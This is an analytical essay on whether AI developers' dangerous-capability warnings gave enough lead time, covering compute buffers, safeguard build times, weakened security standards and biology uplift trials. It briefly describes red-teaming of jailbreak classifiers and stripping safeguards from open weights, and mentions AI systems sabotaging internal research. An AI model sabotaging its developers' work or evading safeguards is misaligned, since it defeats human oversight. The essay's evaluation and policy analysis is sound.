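In 2023, it was reasonable to think that a model's abilities would mostly follow its pretraining. Developers knew they could add some ability afterwards, and Anthropic's first policy allowed for this by treating a model as ASL-3 if further training, tools and prompting could bring it to the dangerous level for less than 1% of the original training cost. The allowance rested on the assumption that developers would find cheap improvements quickly and that expensive ones would show up as added compute.

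Researchers already had evidence that improvements requiring little compute could have large effects. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that most individual techniques of this kind were equivalent to increasing training compute 5x to 30x. Epoch AI lists this estimate alongside newer ones. Anthropic's later informal estimate of 3x a year for all such improvements together looks low by comparison, and Anthropic published no reasoning for it.

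Reasoning models then made the problem much bigger. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more pretraining an ordinary model would have needed to do as well. Ho and his co-author Arden Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models as pretraining compute grew. They found the compute at which the curve reached the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and divided it by the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

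Reasoning models gained about 9x in effective compute on a set of PhD-level science questions, and on the order of 10x across three science and mathematics benchmarks. They probably took less than 20% more physical compute to train, so counting only physical compute would have missed most of the gain.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind Anthropic's warning, was part of this shift. Ho and Berg assume that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which fits Anthropic's description. Their central estimate of the gain is about 10x, with a range of 1x to 100x. They attribute it about equally to the training and to the longer thinking time the model could use when answering, or about 3x each. The two models came out four months apart, and the trend of 10x a year would give a gain of about 2.2x over that time. If the central estimate is right, the model made about a year of ordinary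 progress on these benchmarks in four months.

But the gain on biology may have been much smaller. Anthropic reported that on its questions about biological weapons, the model's thinking mode often did not seem to improve the answers. Of four laboratory benchmarks, longer thinking improved only the one about finding errors in protocols. Ho and Berg also found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked, and small gains on creative writing and on guessing where a photograph was taken. They think reasoning helps most where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming.

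A tenfold increase in effective compute, measured on mathematics, might come with almost no change in one dangerous skill and a large change in another. This matters more for biology than for cyber. A developer can test whether a program breaks into a computer and reward a model for writing one that does. A laboratory procedure takes weeks to check, so the equivalent training is slower and more expensive. A buffer in effective compute would probably run out faster in cyber than the average suggests, and perhaps more slowly in biology, but nobody has published the measurements that would settle this.

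Better tools can raise a model's ability without further training, as the earlier example of GPT-4 Turbo and the software flaw showed. An effective-compute figure based on text prediction would not reflect any of that improvement.

It isn't clear whether gains from reasoning training counted toward the fourfold trigger in Anthropic's 2025 policy. The policy defined the trigger by performance on automated tests in risky domains, so a reasoning model that did much better on those tests should have counted. But in a passage quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company described the trigger as a companion to a separate six-month rule for improvements made after the main training run, which suggests that the fourfold figure excluded such improvements. On that reading, Anthropic could have waited up to six months to fully assess a tenfold gain from reasoning training. In practice, it tested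 Claude 3.7 Sonnet in full and adapted its tests during training to suit the new thinking mode.

Even without reasoning models, the formula would have another problem. It treats a better method as worth the same factor at every scale, but some methods are worth more when a developer uses more compute. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs about thirty times larger. Extrapolating to the size of recent frontier models gives a factor of more than 20,000, though that extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude. If efficiency gains do grow with scale, part of the seemingly steady yearly trend comes from building bigger models, and the trend would slow if model size grew more slowly. A developer setting a buffer could not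 then treat compute and efficiency as independent.

### Capability indices as substitutes

One way around these problems is to measure the finished model instead of its compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The score reflects gains from reasoning training and pretraining alike, and outsiders can calculate it without knowing how a company trained the model. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete, has the same advantages.

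Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. At the later rate, Anthropic's 2.9 months correspond to 3.6 points and OpenAI's 4.7 months to 5.9. These are again predictions from a trend, whereas the measured gap is the difference between the warning model's score and the designated model's score. If Opus 4 scored much more than 3.6 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would mean Opus 4 was an unusually big step.

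The index also shows how a fixed buffer can come to give less warning. If multiplying effective compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points, as Ho's simplified picture implies, and a year of progress after April 2024 brought both a tenfold increase and 15 points, then a sixfold buffer is worth about 12 points. Those 12 points would have lasted 18 months at the earlier pace of 8 points a year, but last only about 9 months at the later pace. A developer that set its buffer in 2023 from the recent record would have had about half the time it expected.

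METR measures the length of the tasks a model can handle, so the comparison is a ratio of task lengths. If the length doubles every seven months, it grows by a third in 2.9 months and by about 60% in 4.7 months. Epoch AI reports that growth on this measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. If the doubling time was seven months before that, it fell to five months, and the length would grow by about 50% in 2.9 months and 90% in 4.7 months. If a model could handle one-hour tasks at the time of Anthropic's warning, its successor could handle tasks of about an hour and a half.

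OpenAI's 2026 models provide a measured example, although it concerns cyber capability. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical cyber level. In September, Epoch AI scored Astra at 166 on its index of general ability and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. At 15 points a year, the 4-point gap amounts to about 3.2 months of progress, so Astra was an ordinary step up from Sol in general ability. Someone watching only the index would have had no particular reason to expect that OpenAI would have to consider its highest cyber level when it moved from Sol to Astra.

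The same scores show why a general index is a weak guide to specific dangers. Astra was two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software engineering. The ranking could also reverse for biology, and neither the ECI nor the time horizon measures how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. Companies also have reasons to train for well-known benchmarks, and doing so can raise a score faster than real ability.

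Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical method on 4 November 2026, partly to estimate uncertainty better. Anyone measuring the gap between two models should take both scores from the same version, because the gaps in question are only a few points and a change of method could easily move a score by that much.

A developer can estimate effective compute better than outsiders can, since it can run the same dangerous-capability tests on both models and fit the relationship between score and compute itself. Anthropic made a statement of this kind about Opus 4.1. If it had also said in May 2025 whether Opus 4 was above or below a fourfold increase over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the public would have known whether the February warning had covered a normal step or an unusually large one.

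## Warning time against the time safeguards take

A warning's lead time has to be compared with the time safeguards take, because months or effective compute alone cannot show whether the warning came early enough to act on. Three months is plenty for a developer that only has to adjust a filter, but very little for one that has to change how its whole staff works with model weights. Adjusting a filter often takes 1 to 10 days, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The safeguard margin measures lead time relative to the work it has to cover.

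Anthropic issued its formal warning in February 2025, 2.9 months before it designated Claude Opus 4. The safeguards took between 7 and 20 months to build, depending on the start date used. They were ready on release day because Anthropic had started work long before its test results justified a warning.

### Anthropic's build

In September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it was preparing the ASL-3 measures and had already started on the security part. It expected the measures to take "substantial effort, investment, and planning". In a post that July, it had discussed one of the main controls, requiring a second person's approval for access to model weights.

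By May 2024 three teams were developing the standard, according to Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). About 8% of employees worked in areas related to security. Anthropic expected the new security rules to change every part of its employees' daily work, and it was relying on peer review, which staff already practised, to make the rules bearable. The protections against misuse were less advanced, and Anthropic planned to scale up research on classifiers, models that detect harmful requests and answers.

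In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan with four layers of protection against misuse:

- controls on who gets which kind of access
- classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time
- slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards
- a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's protections

Many of the security measures were already in place by then.

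The first big test of the classifiers appeared in a January 2025 paper. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by an early version, and participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it. None found a universal jailbreak (one that works across most questions) that drew answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's. In a later public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got past them on all eight, each taking at least an estimated 33 hours.

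When Anthropic gave its warning on 24 February 2025, it reported "significant progress towards ASL-3 readiness" and said it was speeding up work on classifiers and monitoring. Before launching Opus 4, it put the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and paid outsiders to break them. On 22 May, when it activated the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic reported that it had also added more than 100 security controls.

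The table compares the time from each of these dates to activation with the 2.9 months after the warning. The last column gives the shortfall if the work had begun on the day of the warning and taken just as long.

| Starting point | Months to activation | Shortfall in months |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023: measures in preparation | 20.1 | 17.2 |
| May 2024: three teams at work, classifiers planned | 12.1 | 9.2 |
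| October 2024: detailed plan published | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| January 2025: classifier paper | About 4 | About 1 |

These are elapsed times, and a company in a hurry could have assigned more people. The build also had no firm deadline for most of the 20 months. The October 2024 row is probably the fairest comparison, because by then Anthropic knew what it wanted to build. But it makes the warning look a little more adequate than it was, since much of the security work was already done.

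### Why the margin on release day is always zero

The safeguard margin is the crossing date minus the date the safeguards are ready. If the designation date is used in place of the unknown crossing date, Anthropic's margin was zero, because it designated the model, released it and activated the safeguards on the same day.

Any developer that obeys a rule against releasing a dangerous model without safeguards will have a margin of at least zero on this measure, because if the safeguards are late, the developer delays the release and the designation date moves with it. The margin therefore shows whether the developer kept its rule, but not whether it had enough warning.

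Someone can steal a model as soon as it exists, so the margin for theft is separate from the margin for misuse. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic needed the security standard in place to store such a model, but could continue training without the protections against misuse. If Opus 4 existed in nearly final form 30 days before release, and Anthropic finished the security measures only on 22 May, the margin would be zero for misuse by customers and minus 30 days for theft. The theft margin would be better if the security measures were ready sooner, which is quite possible because many were already in place in 2024.

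If staff were late, the policy also let them use quicker measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If that failed, they had to delete the weights. A negative margin of a few weeks is therefore less alarming if the developer has a stopgap ready, and the stopgap needs much less warning.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has not said when it began work on its biology safeguards, so the time they took can only be bounded. In its post of 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had already added initial versions to many of its models, including o3. The safeguards included monitors that block suspicious biology answers, backed by human reviewers.

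Building all this in the 29 days between the June post and the release of ChatGPT agent would have been very hard, and the work began before the post. The February warning, 4.7 months before the designation, may have started it, but OpenAI also described two years of tracking its models' capabilities and reducing risks before launch. The build therefore took more than one month, and probably much more.

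A count of months does not capture the benefit OpenAI got from running its safeguards on models that did not yet need them. It used the experience to improve its detection systems and fix problems in human review. If the version on o3 had been good enough for ChatGPT agent, the safeguards would have been ready before 18 June and the margin would have been at least a month. OpenAI called them initial versions and kept changing them, so the true margin is probably smaller.

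Google DeepMind announced its biology alert on the day it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, leaving no public interval between the two. The protections it added to that model must therefore have existed before the announcement, but Google has not published when work on them began.

Its cyber alert gave far more time. By August 2026 it had lasted 14 months, about twice as long as Anthropic took to go from its published plan to activation, though shorter than the full 20 months. Cyber safeguards may also take longer to build, because the same request can come from an attacker or from someone testing their own company's defences.

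| Warning | Months to designation | Earliest dated work on safeguards | Build time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology, February 2025 | 2.9 | By September 2023 | At least 20.1 |
| OpenAI, biology, February 2025 | 4.7 | Before 18 June 2025 | More than 1.0 |
| OpenAI, biology, June 2025 | 1.0 | Before 18 June 2025 | More than 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind, biology, August 2025 | None by August 2026 | Before 1 August 2025 | Unknown |
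| Google DeepMind, cyber, June 2025 | At least 14.3 | No date published | Unknown |

Only the first row allows a proper comparison. A developer could fill in the others by publishing, with each designation, the dates it started and finished work on the safeguards.

### What started the work

Anthropic began the security work in the Claude 2 era because it forecast that the requirements might matter within two years, so the 20 months should not be credited to the tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

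Anthropic also seems to have built the classifiers more because of its policy than because of any test result. Karnofsky (2026), who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy and writes in a personal capacity, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that researchers made the classifiers a priority largely because the policy put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks. Many other departments then had to cooperate. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run, while others dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked or made sure that cloud partners ran the same protections. He doubts that the company would have managed this without a publicly declared goal.

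Karnofsky has an interest in showing that the policy worked, but he is also one of its harsher critics. He isn't sure that this goal was worth the effort.

The February test results had a smaller effect. They led Anthropic to speed up its work on the classifiers and to commit in advance to the stronger protections for its next top model. If the final stage of that work took three months, and tests on Opus 4 itself would have raised the alarm one month before the planned launch, then the February warning prevented a two-month delay. Both numbers are invented, but the actual delay avoided was probably about that long.

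Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure on staff in 2023 and 2024 came from everyone at the company knowing that the goal was public and had the leadership's support. He gives much less weight to the threat of having to stop training. If he is right, a public deadline with no test attached might have had much of the same effect. A defender of early-warning evaluations could answer that a threshold has no force unless someone tests for it. This is partly right, because staff would have felt less pressure if they had believed that no test could ever trigger the requirement.

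It is harder to rely on anticipation for the next level of safeguards, ASL-4. When Karnofsky wrote in February 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. These thresholds were for giving substantial help to state weapons programmes and for dramatically speeding up AI research. Two years is eight times the warning that preceded Opus 4, but Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state attackers in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

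Anthropic cited a RAND report on the security of model weights when it announced the new policy. RAND judged its highest security level "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. If nobody knows how to build a safeguard, the time needed has no known upper limit, so no warning can be sure to be long enough. Karnofsky describes this problem at Anthropic, where the ASL-4 goals felt so daunting and abstract that staff could either try long shots or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirement would not take effect soon.

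In February 2026 Anthropic stopped making release depend on finishing the higher safeguards. Its policy now requires a published roadmap of what it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". The margin between warning time and safeguard time is still worth calculating for those goals, but Anthropic can now miss one without having to hold back a release.

### When the requirement changes

A developer can also improve the margin without building anything, by lowering its safeguard standard shortly before a deadline. Suppose a security standard still needs four months of work on launch day, so the margin is minus four months. If the company removes the unfinished part from the standard a week before launch, the margin becomes zero.

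Anthropic changed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. The standard requires strong protection against most attackers trying to steal model weights. Before the change, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded two broader groups, sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

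Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened its security requirement just before it had to meet it. They pointed out that the company had not explained which systems "process model weights", so the exclusion might cover a large share of its technical staff. They also doubted that it could keep out criminal hackers without protecting against employees, since hackers often break in through an employee's account.

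Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" on its website and gave its reasons in the policy. It argued that the danger from biology comes mainly from many people getting a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It said the few employees able to steal the weights would add little to that risk. For the threshold on automating junior research work, it argued that the danger comes mostly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, so theft hardly matters.

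The argument about numbers is reasonable if a thief keeps the model, but weaker if the thief sells or publishes the model, because a single theft then gives everyone access. Anthropic's 2023 policy warned that a stolen ASL-3 model in the hands of a malicious actor would carry a significant risk of catastrophe.

It is less certain that Anthropic would have missed the old standard. Karnofsky says that staff disagreed about what it required. Some thought it meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access, which he calls unrealistic in the time available. Others aimed for a lower bar, which he thinks the company probably met even without one of its main new measures, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The old text excluded so few insiders that the stricter reading seems better. On that reading, Anthropic would probably have fallen short on 22 May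 if it had not changed the text. It did have some protection against insiders, since any employee who wanted access to the weights still needed a colleague's approval.

The new footnote came up again in late 2025, when Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where a senior executive could order staff to extract the weights. The standard listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it covered. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. In a brief later reply, he told Habryka that the May change answered the concern, which means treating people at the data centre companies as insiders. Habryka estimated that this reading excludes 2,000 to 3,000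 people, compared with 50 to 100 on the reading he thought natural. An Anthropic employee disputed this and thought that most of the people covered worked at Anthropic.

Anthropic also changed its policy on 31 March 2025, between the February warning and the May change. It dropped its promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it developed a model at the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said that the company had a defined process for changing it. Dropping the promise removed work that the 2023 policy had required before a model like Opus 4.

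By the end of the 20-month build, Anthropic was also working to a less demanding security standard than when it started. In 2023 the standard was that even states should be unable to steal the weights "without significant expense". By 2025 it no longer covered state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic.

Anyone calculating a margin can limit this problem by using the standard as it stood on the warning date, which for Anthropic is the October 2024 version of the policy. They can list later changes separately, with dates and reasons. A change made for a good reason, such as new evidence about how attacks happen, would still count in the company's favour, but it would not look like faster work.

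Even a fixed standard leaves room for judgement about when it is met. The ASL-3 rules on misuse require a developer to be "robust to persistent attempts". Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and argued that the burden of demanding perfect protection would outweigh the benefit. It deployed smaller classifiers than the ones in the public challenge and tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, and it acknowledged that these changes might make them less robust.

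Under its standard, Anthropic expected 5–10% of employees to work on security, and 5.2% did when it activated the standard. That was within the range but below the 8% it had reported a year earlier, when it expected the share to grow. The company may have hired faster in other areas or counted differently.

The people making these judgements may also be under pressure. Karnofsky says he felt an enormous push to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the next level of dangerous abilities and that its safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. Wrongly denying a crossing moves the recorded crossing date later, and declaring safeguards ready too soon moves the recorded readiness date earlier, so both errors make the margin look larger than it is.

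### How soon downloadable models catch up

A developer's safeguards protect only its own models. Once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, anyone can run it and can often remove its safeguards with a little extra training. For that reason, Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that it may be impossible for a model with public weights to pass the tests that ASL-3 requires.

On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) from benchmark scores by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By his figures, the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cyber alone, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight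 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

For a government or a public health agency, the time to prepare is the developer's lead time plus this lag. With a three-month lag, Anthropic's warning would have given the public 5.9 months before a downloadable model matched Opus 4, and OpenAI's June 2025 announcement would have given 4.0 months. OpenAI's cyber warning of November 2025 came 2.6 months before the designation, so a lag of six to seven months would give roughly nine months. These totals apply lags measured in October and December 2026 to warnings from 2025, when the lags may have been different.

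Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the lag for biology. It could be longer than three months, because practical laboratory skill may not improve at the same rate as benchmark scores, or shorter, if the makers of downloadable models train them on answers from closed models.

Raschka's comparison includes closed models only if the public can use them, and in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of its new advanced models. If the leading companies keep their best models internal, the measured gap will shrink even if downloadable models improve no faster than before, so a smaller gap would not necessarily mean that dangerous abilities are spreading more quickly. The date that matters for preparation is when a downloadable model first has the ability.

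Holding a model back may also slow its followers, because they can't learn from its answers until they can use it. If a developer delays a release by three months to finish its safeguards, the lag might therefore shrink by less than three months. How much it shrinks depends on how heavily the followers rely on copying, which outsiders can't easily measure.

The lag also limits the benefit of safeguards. Anthropic spent at least 20 months on safeguards that, with a three-month lag, would protect any one level of ability for about three months before an unguarded equivalent appeared. The same classifiers and security controls carry over to the next model, however, so the company keeps the most capable model guarded as long as it stays ahead. Repairs are a greater problem because a fix could take the full three months. Anthropic says that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness could take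 weeks to months to fix.

Much of the work that takes longest therefore falls outside the AI companies. In its June 2025 post, OpenAI called for stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, better early detection of new pathogens, and more investment in biosecurity. It also warned that widely available AI with biology skills might soon coincide with easier access to synthesis tools. Unlike a classifier, those defences would still work after someone published a model's weights, but a few months is very little time to build them.

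## Evidence on when thresholds were crossed

Nobody knows when a model first crossed a biology threshold, so the lead times and safeguard margins so far have used designation dates. Different kinds of evidence give different answers. Tests that compare models with experts suggest the crossing came by February 2025. Claude Opus 4 fell just short of the cut-off in Anthropic's planning trial in May 2025. Researchers saw no clear sign of a crossing by August 2025 in the largest laboratory trial with novices.

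### What the designations said

When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" and that it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold. Several outside testers had told the company that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Biosecurity staff at the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model over three days and reported substantially more risk in some steps of making a weapon. They also saw it make critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

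The designation was provisional. Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if more testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also warned that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. Testing therefore takes longest around the date a model crosses one.

OpenAI gave similar grounds for its precautionary designation of ChatGPT agent in July 2025, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither company's statement shows when a threshold was crossed, because a precautionary designation can come before or after the crossing.

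### Whether the companies settled the question

Nine months later, in its first Risk Report (February 2026), Anthropic wrote that it was still significantly uncertain about the risk that Opus 4 and its later models posed. It had not run its main uplift trial on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and reported the old results for Opus 4 instead. Anthropic now uses that trial only for weaker models, to decide whether they need the stronger protections. Models with general abilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4 get them automatically.

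Later models are therefore compared with Opus 4, although nobody knows whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable way to choose safeguards, but it removed the main reason to find out whether it did. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, Anthropic similarly acknowledged that it may analyse a threshold in less detail when it already has the necessary safeguards, because the answer then matters less to its risk assessment. It also found it "hard to be confident" whether the model passed CB-1, the successor to the CBRN-3 threshold.

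Anthropic's wording became firmer in June 2026, when it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. In its August Risk Report, it said it was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold, according to a news summary on the trading site Webull. Both statements describe how the company behaves. They don't identify the first model to cross or establish that Opus 4 had crossed a year earlier.

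OpenAI does not appear to have published a later finding on whether ChatGPT agent crossed the threshold. Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has reported resolving a doubtful biology case. It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was below its threshold.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic's trial is useful for dating when a threshold was crossed because the company published a numerical cut-off for the trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

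The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided each Claude group's score by the control group's, which gave an uplift of 1.70x for Sonnet 4 and 2.53x for Opus 4. Deloitte had updated its grading since the trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose uplift was 1.53x on the new scale.

Anthropic judged that an uplift of up to 2.8x would keep the risk acceptable and that 5x or more would create significant additional risk. By the 2.8x figure, no Claude model had crossed the threshold by May 2025. But with a control score of 25%, a group needed only 70% to reach 2.8x, and the control and Opus 4 scores each had a margin of 13 points either way. With the two scores at opposite ends of their ranges, the uplift could be as low as 1.3x or as high as 6.3x.

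No group could have reached the upper figure, since a perfect score is only four times 25%. Anthropic also offered an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was out of reach too, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could therefore reassure the company or leave it in doubt, but it could hardly have proved that a model was dangerous.

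A straight line from Sonnet's 1.53x in February 2025 to Opus's 2.53x in May reaches the 2.8x threshold in mid-June 2025. A line through the two Sonnet models reaches it only in December 2026, but that line is probably too flat, because Anthropic tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was likely less capable than the final one. The Opus line matters more for safety, because the threshold is crossed when the strongest model reaches it. However, it compares a mid-sized model with a large one and rests on two small trials.

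Every participant's plan also contained a critical failure, and Anthropic considers written trials a much weaker proxy for real attacks than the numbers imply. The trial therefore suggests that the threshold was crossed soon after May 2025, if at all.

### Tests against experts

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published in 2025, gives a much earlier date. Its questions on practical virology combine text and images, and in the strictest version a model must select every correct answer and no wrong ones. Anthropic counted its cut-off as reached if a model matched the expert average of 22.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.7%, so a Claude model had passed the cut-off by the day of Anthropic's February 2025 warning. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

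Anthropic's other written tests gave later dates:

- In two long virology tasks, an AI agent had to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols. A score below 50% counted as reassuring and one above 80% as a sign that the model needed ASL-3. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. By February 2026, newer models had scored 89% and 91%.
- On four parts of LAB-Bench, a public test of skills used in biology research, the cut-off was human-level performance on all four. Opus 4 reached it on three, and Opus 4.6 reached it on all four.
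- On the 33 questions about biological weapons, the cut-off was matching or beating experts on at least 27, well above the score of Opus 4. Anthropic considers this test unreliable because people grade the answers.

If the long virology tasks and LAB-Bench measured the threshold directly, their results would mean it was crossed between May 2025 and February 2026. But most of the improvement on the virology tasks came from designing genetic sequences, and much less came from the laboratory protocols that a novice would have to follow.

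All these tests measure what a model knows or can do on its own, whereas the threshold is about how much it helps a person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) comes closer, because it gave novices written biology tests with and without AI. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or about 3.4 times. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds.

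On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, more than five times the 5.1% scored by novices without it. If experts were scored the same way, novices with AI did better than the average expert. The increase would also exceed both of Anthropic's cut-offs, although the company set those for a different task. This suggests a threshold was crossed before the researchers published in February 2026, and possibly well before.

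### A laboratory trial with novices

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial to test whether this advantage carries over to hands-on work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

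Opus 4 was among those models from the first day, so the trial is the nearest thing to a direct test of the model that Anthropic had designated. The researchers counted how many people completed the three core tasks:

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the core tasks was not statistically significant. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed significance overall but was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. People with AI also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

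Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Even the top of this range is below the 2.8x that Anthropic considered acceptable in its planning trial. The comparison is rough, because Hong and colleagues measured success in a laboratory, while Anthropic measured the quality of a written plan. Still, the trial suggests that the models of August 2025 had not crossed the threshold, or had crossed only a low version of it.

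The strongest reason to doubt this is that few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, an effect many people would consider significant help.

There were signs of a smaller effect. At 21 of the 22 steps in the work, more people in the AI group than in the comparison group got that far. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn this head start into a finished product.

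The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to the model. However, people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, which suggests that extra use alone would not have helped. METR thinks trials like this might underestimate what a model could do in the real world, because people need time to learn to use it and outsiders may take months to build tools around it. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

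The result surprised forecasters. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. After seeing the result, most slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

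The trial also shows how long the detection lag can be. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. METR counted four frontier model launches during the trial.

### Trials of 2026 models

Anthropic ran two uplift trials on Claude Mythos Preview, neither with novices. In one, experts wrote a detailed protocol for producing a difficult virus already described in published work, and their results were better than with earlier models. In the other, people with biology PhDs constructed scenarios for a catastrophic attack. None of them produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and neither did the model working as an agent.

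The trial with PhDs tested for CB-2, the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons, so it provides little evidence of when a model first gave significant help to someone with an undergraduate degree. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could provide specific information that might save even experts substantial time. That suggests a model had crossed the lower threshold by April 2026, if time saved for experts is a good guide to help for novices. It may not be, because according to Hong and colleagues, experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which novices often can't do.

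The evidence on the newest models depends heavily on judgement. MCNAIR's outside review of the Claude Mythos 5.1 assessment found that Anthropic based its CB-2 decision mostly on how the model performed in sessions with human testers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it held its judgement about new kinds of weapons "with some uncertainty".

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. METR suggested running such trials about twice a year, and on that schedule two more would have finished by August 2026. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which METR considers affordable. Staffing was the main obstacle, since a team of four had worked on the trial for more than a year.

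The table sets out the date that each piece of evidence for biology would give if it were the only one.

| Evidence | Result | Implied crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet above the expert average | By February 2025 |
| Planning trial | Opus 4 at 2.53x, against a cut-off of 2.8x | Soon after May 2025, if at all |
| Long virology tasks and LAB-Bench | Opus 4 met some cut-offs, later models met all | May 2025 to February 2026 |
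| Written tests with novices | About 3.4 times the accuracy with AI | By February 2026 |
| Laboratory trial with novices | No significant difference in the core tasks | After August 2025, if at all |
| Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 | Treated as having CB-1 capabilities | By June 2026, as a precaution |

### Why there may be no single date

Better trials would narrow these dates but might not lead to a single one, because the thresholds depend on phrases such as "significantly help" and the companies have not agreed on a number for them. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold uses the same phrase. In the Mythos Preview system card, the company conceded that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and "many other models" already gave significant help because they made people more productive in general. It said this reading did not match the risks it was worried about and that it would probably revise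 the policy.

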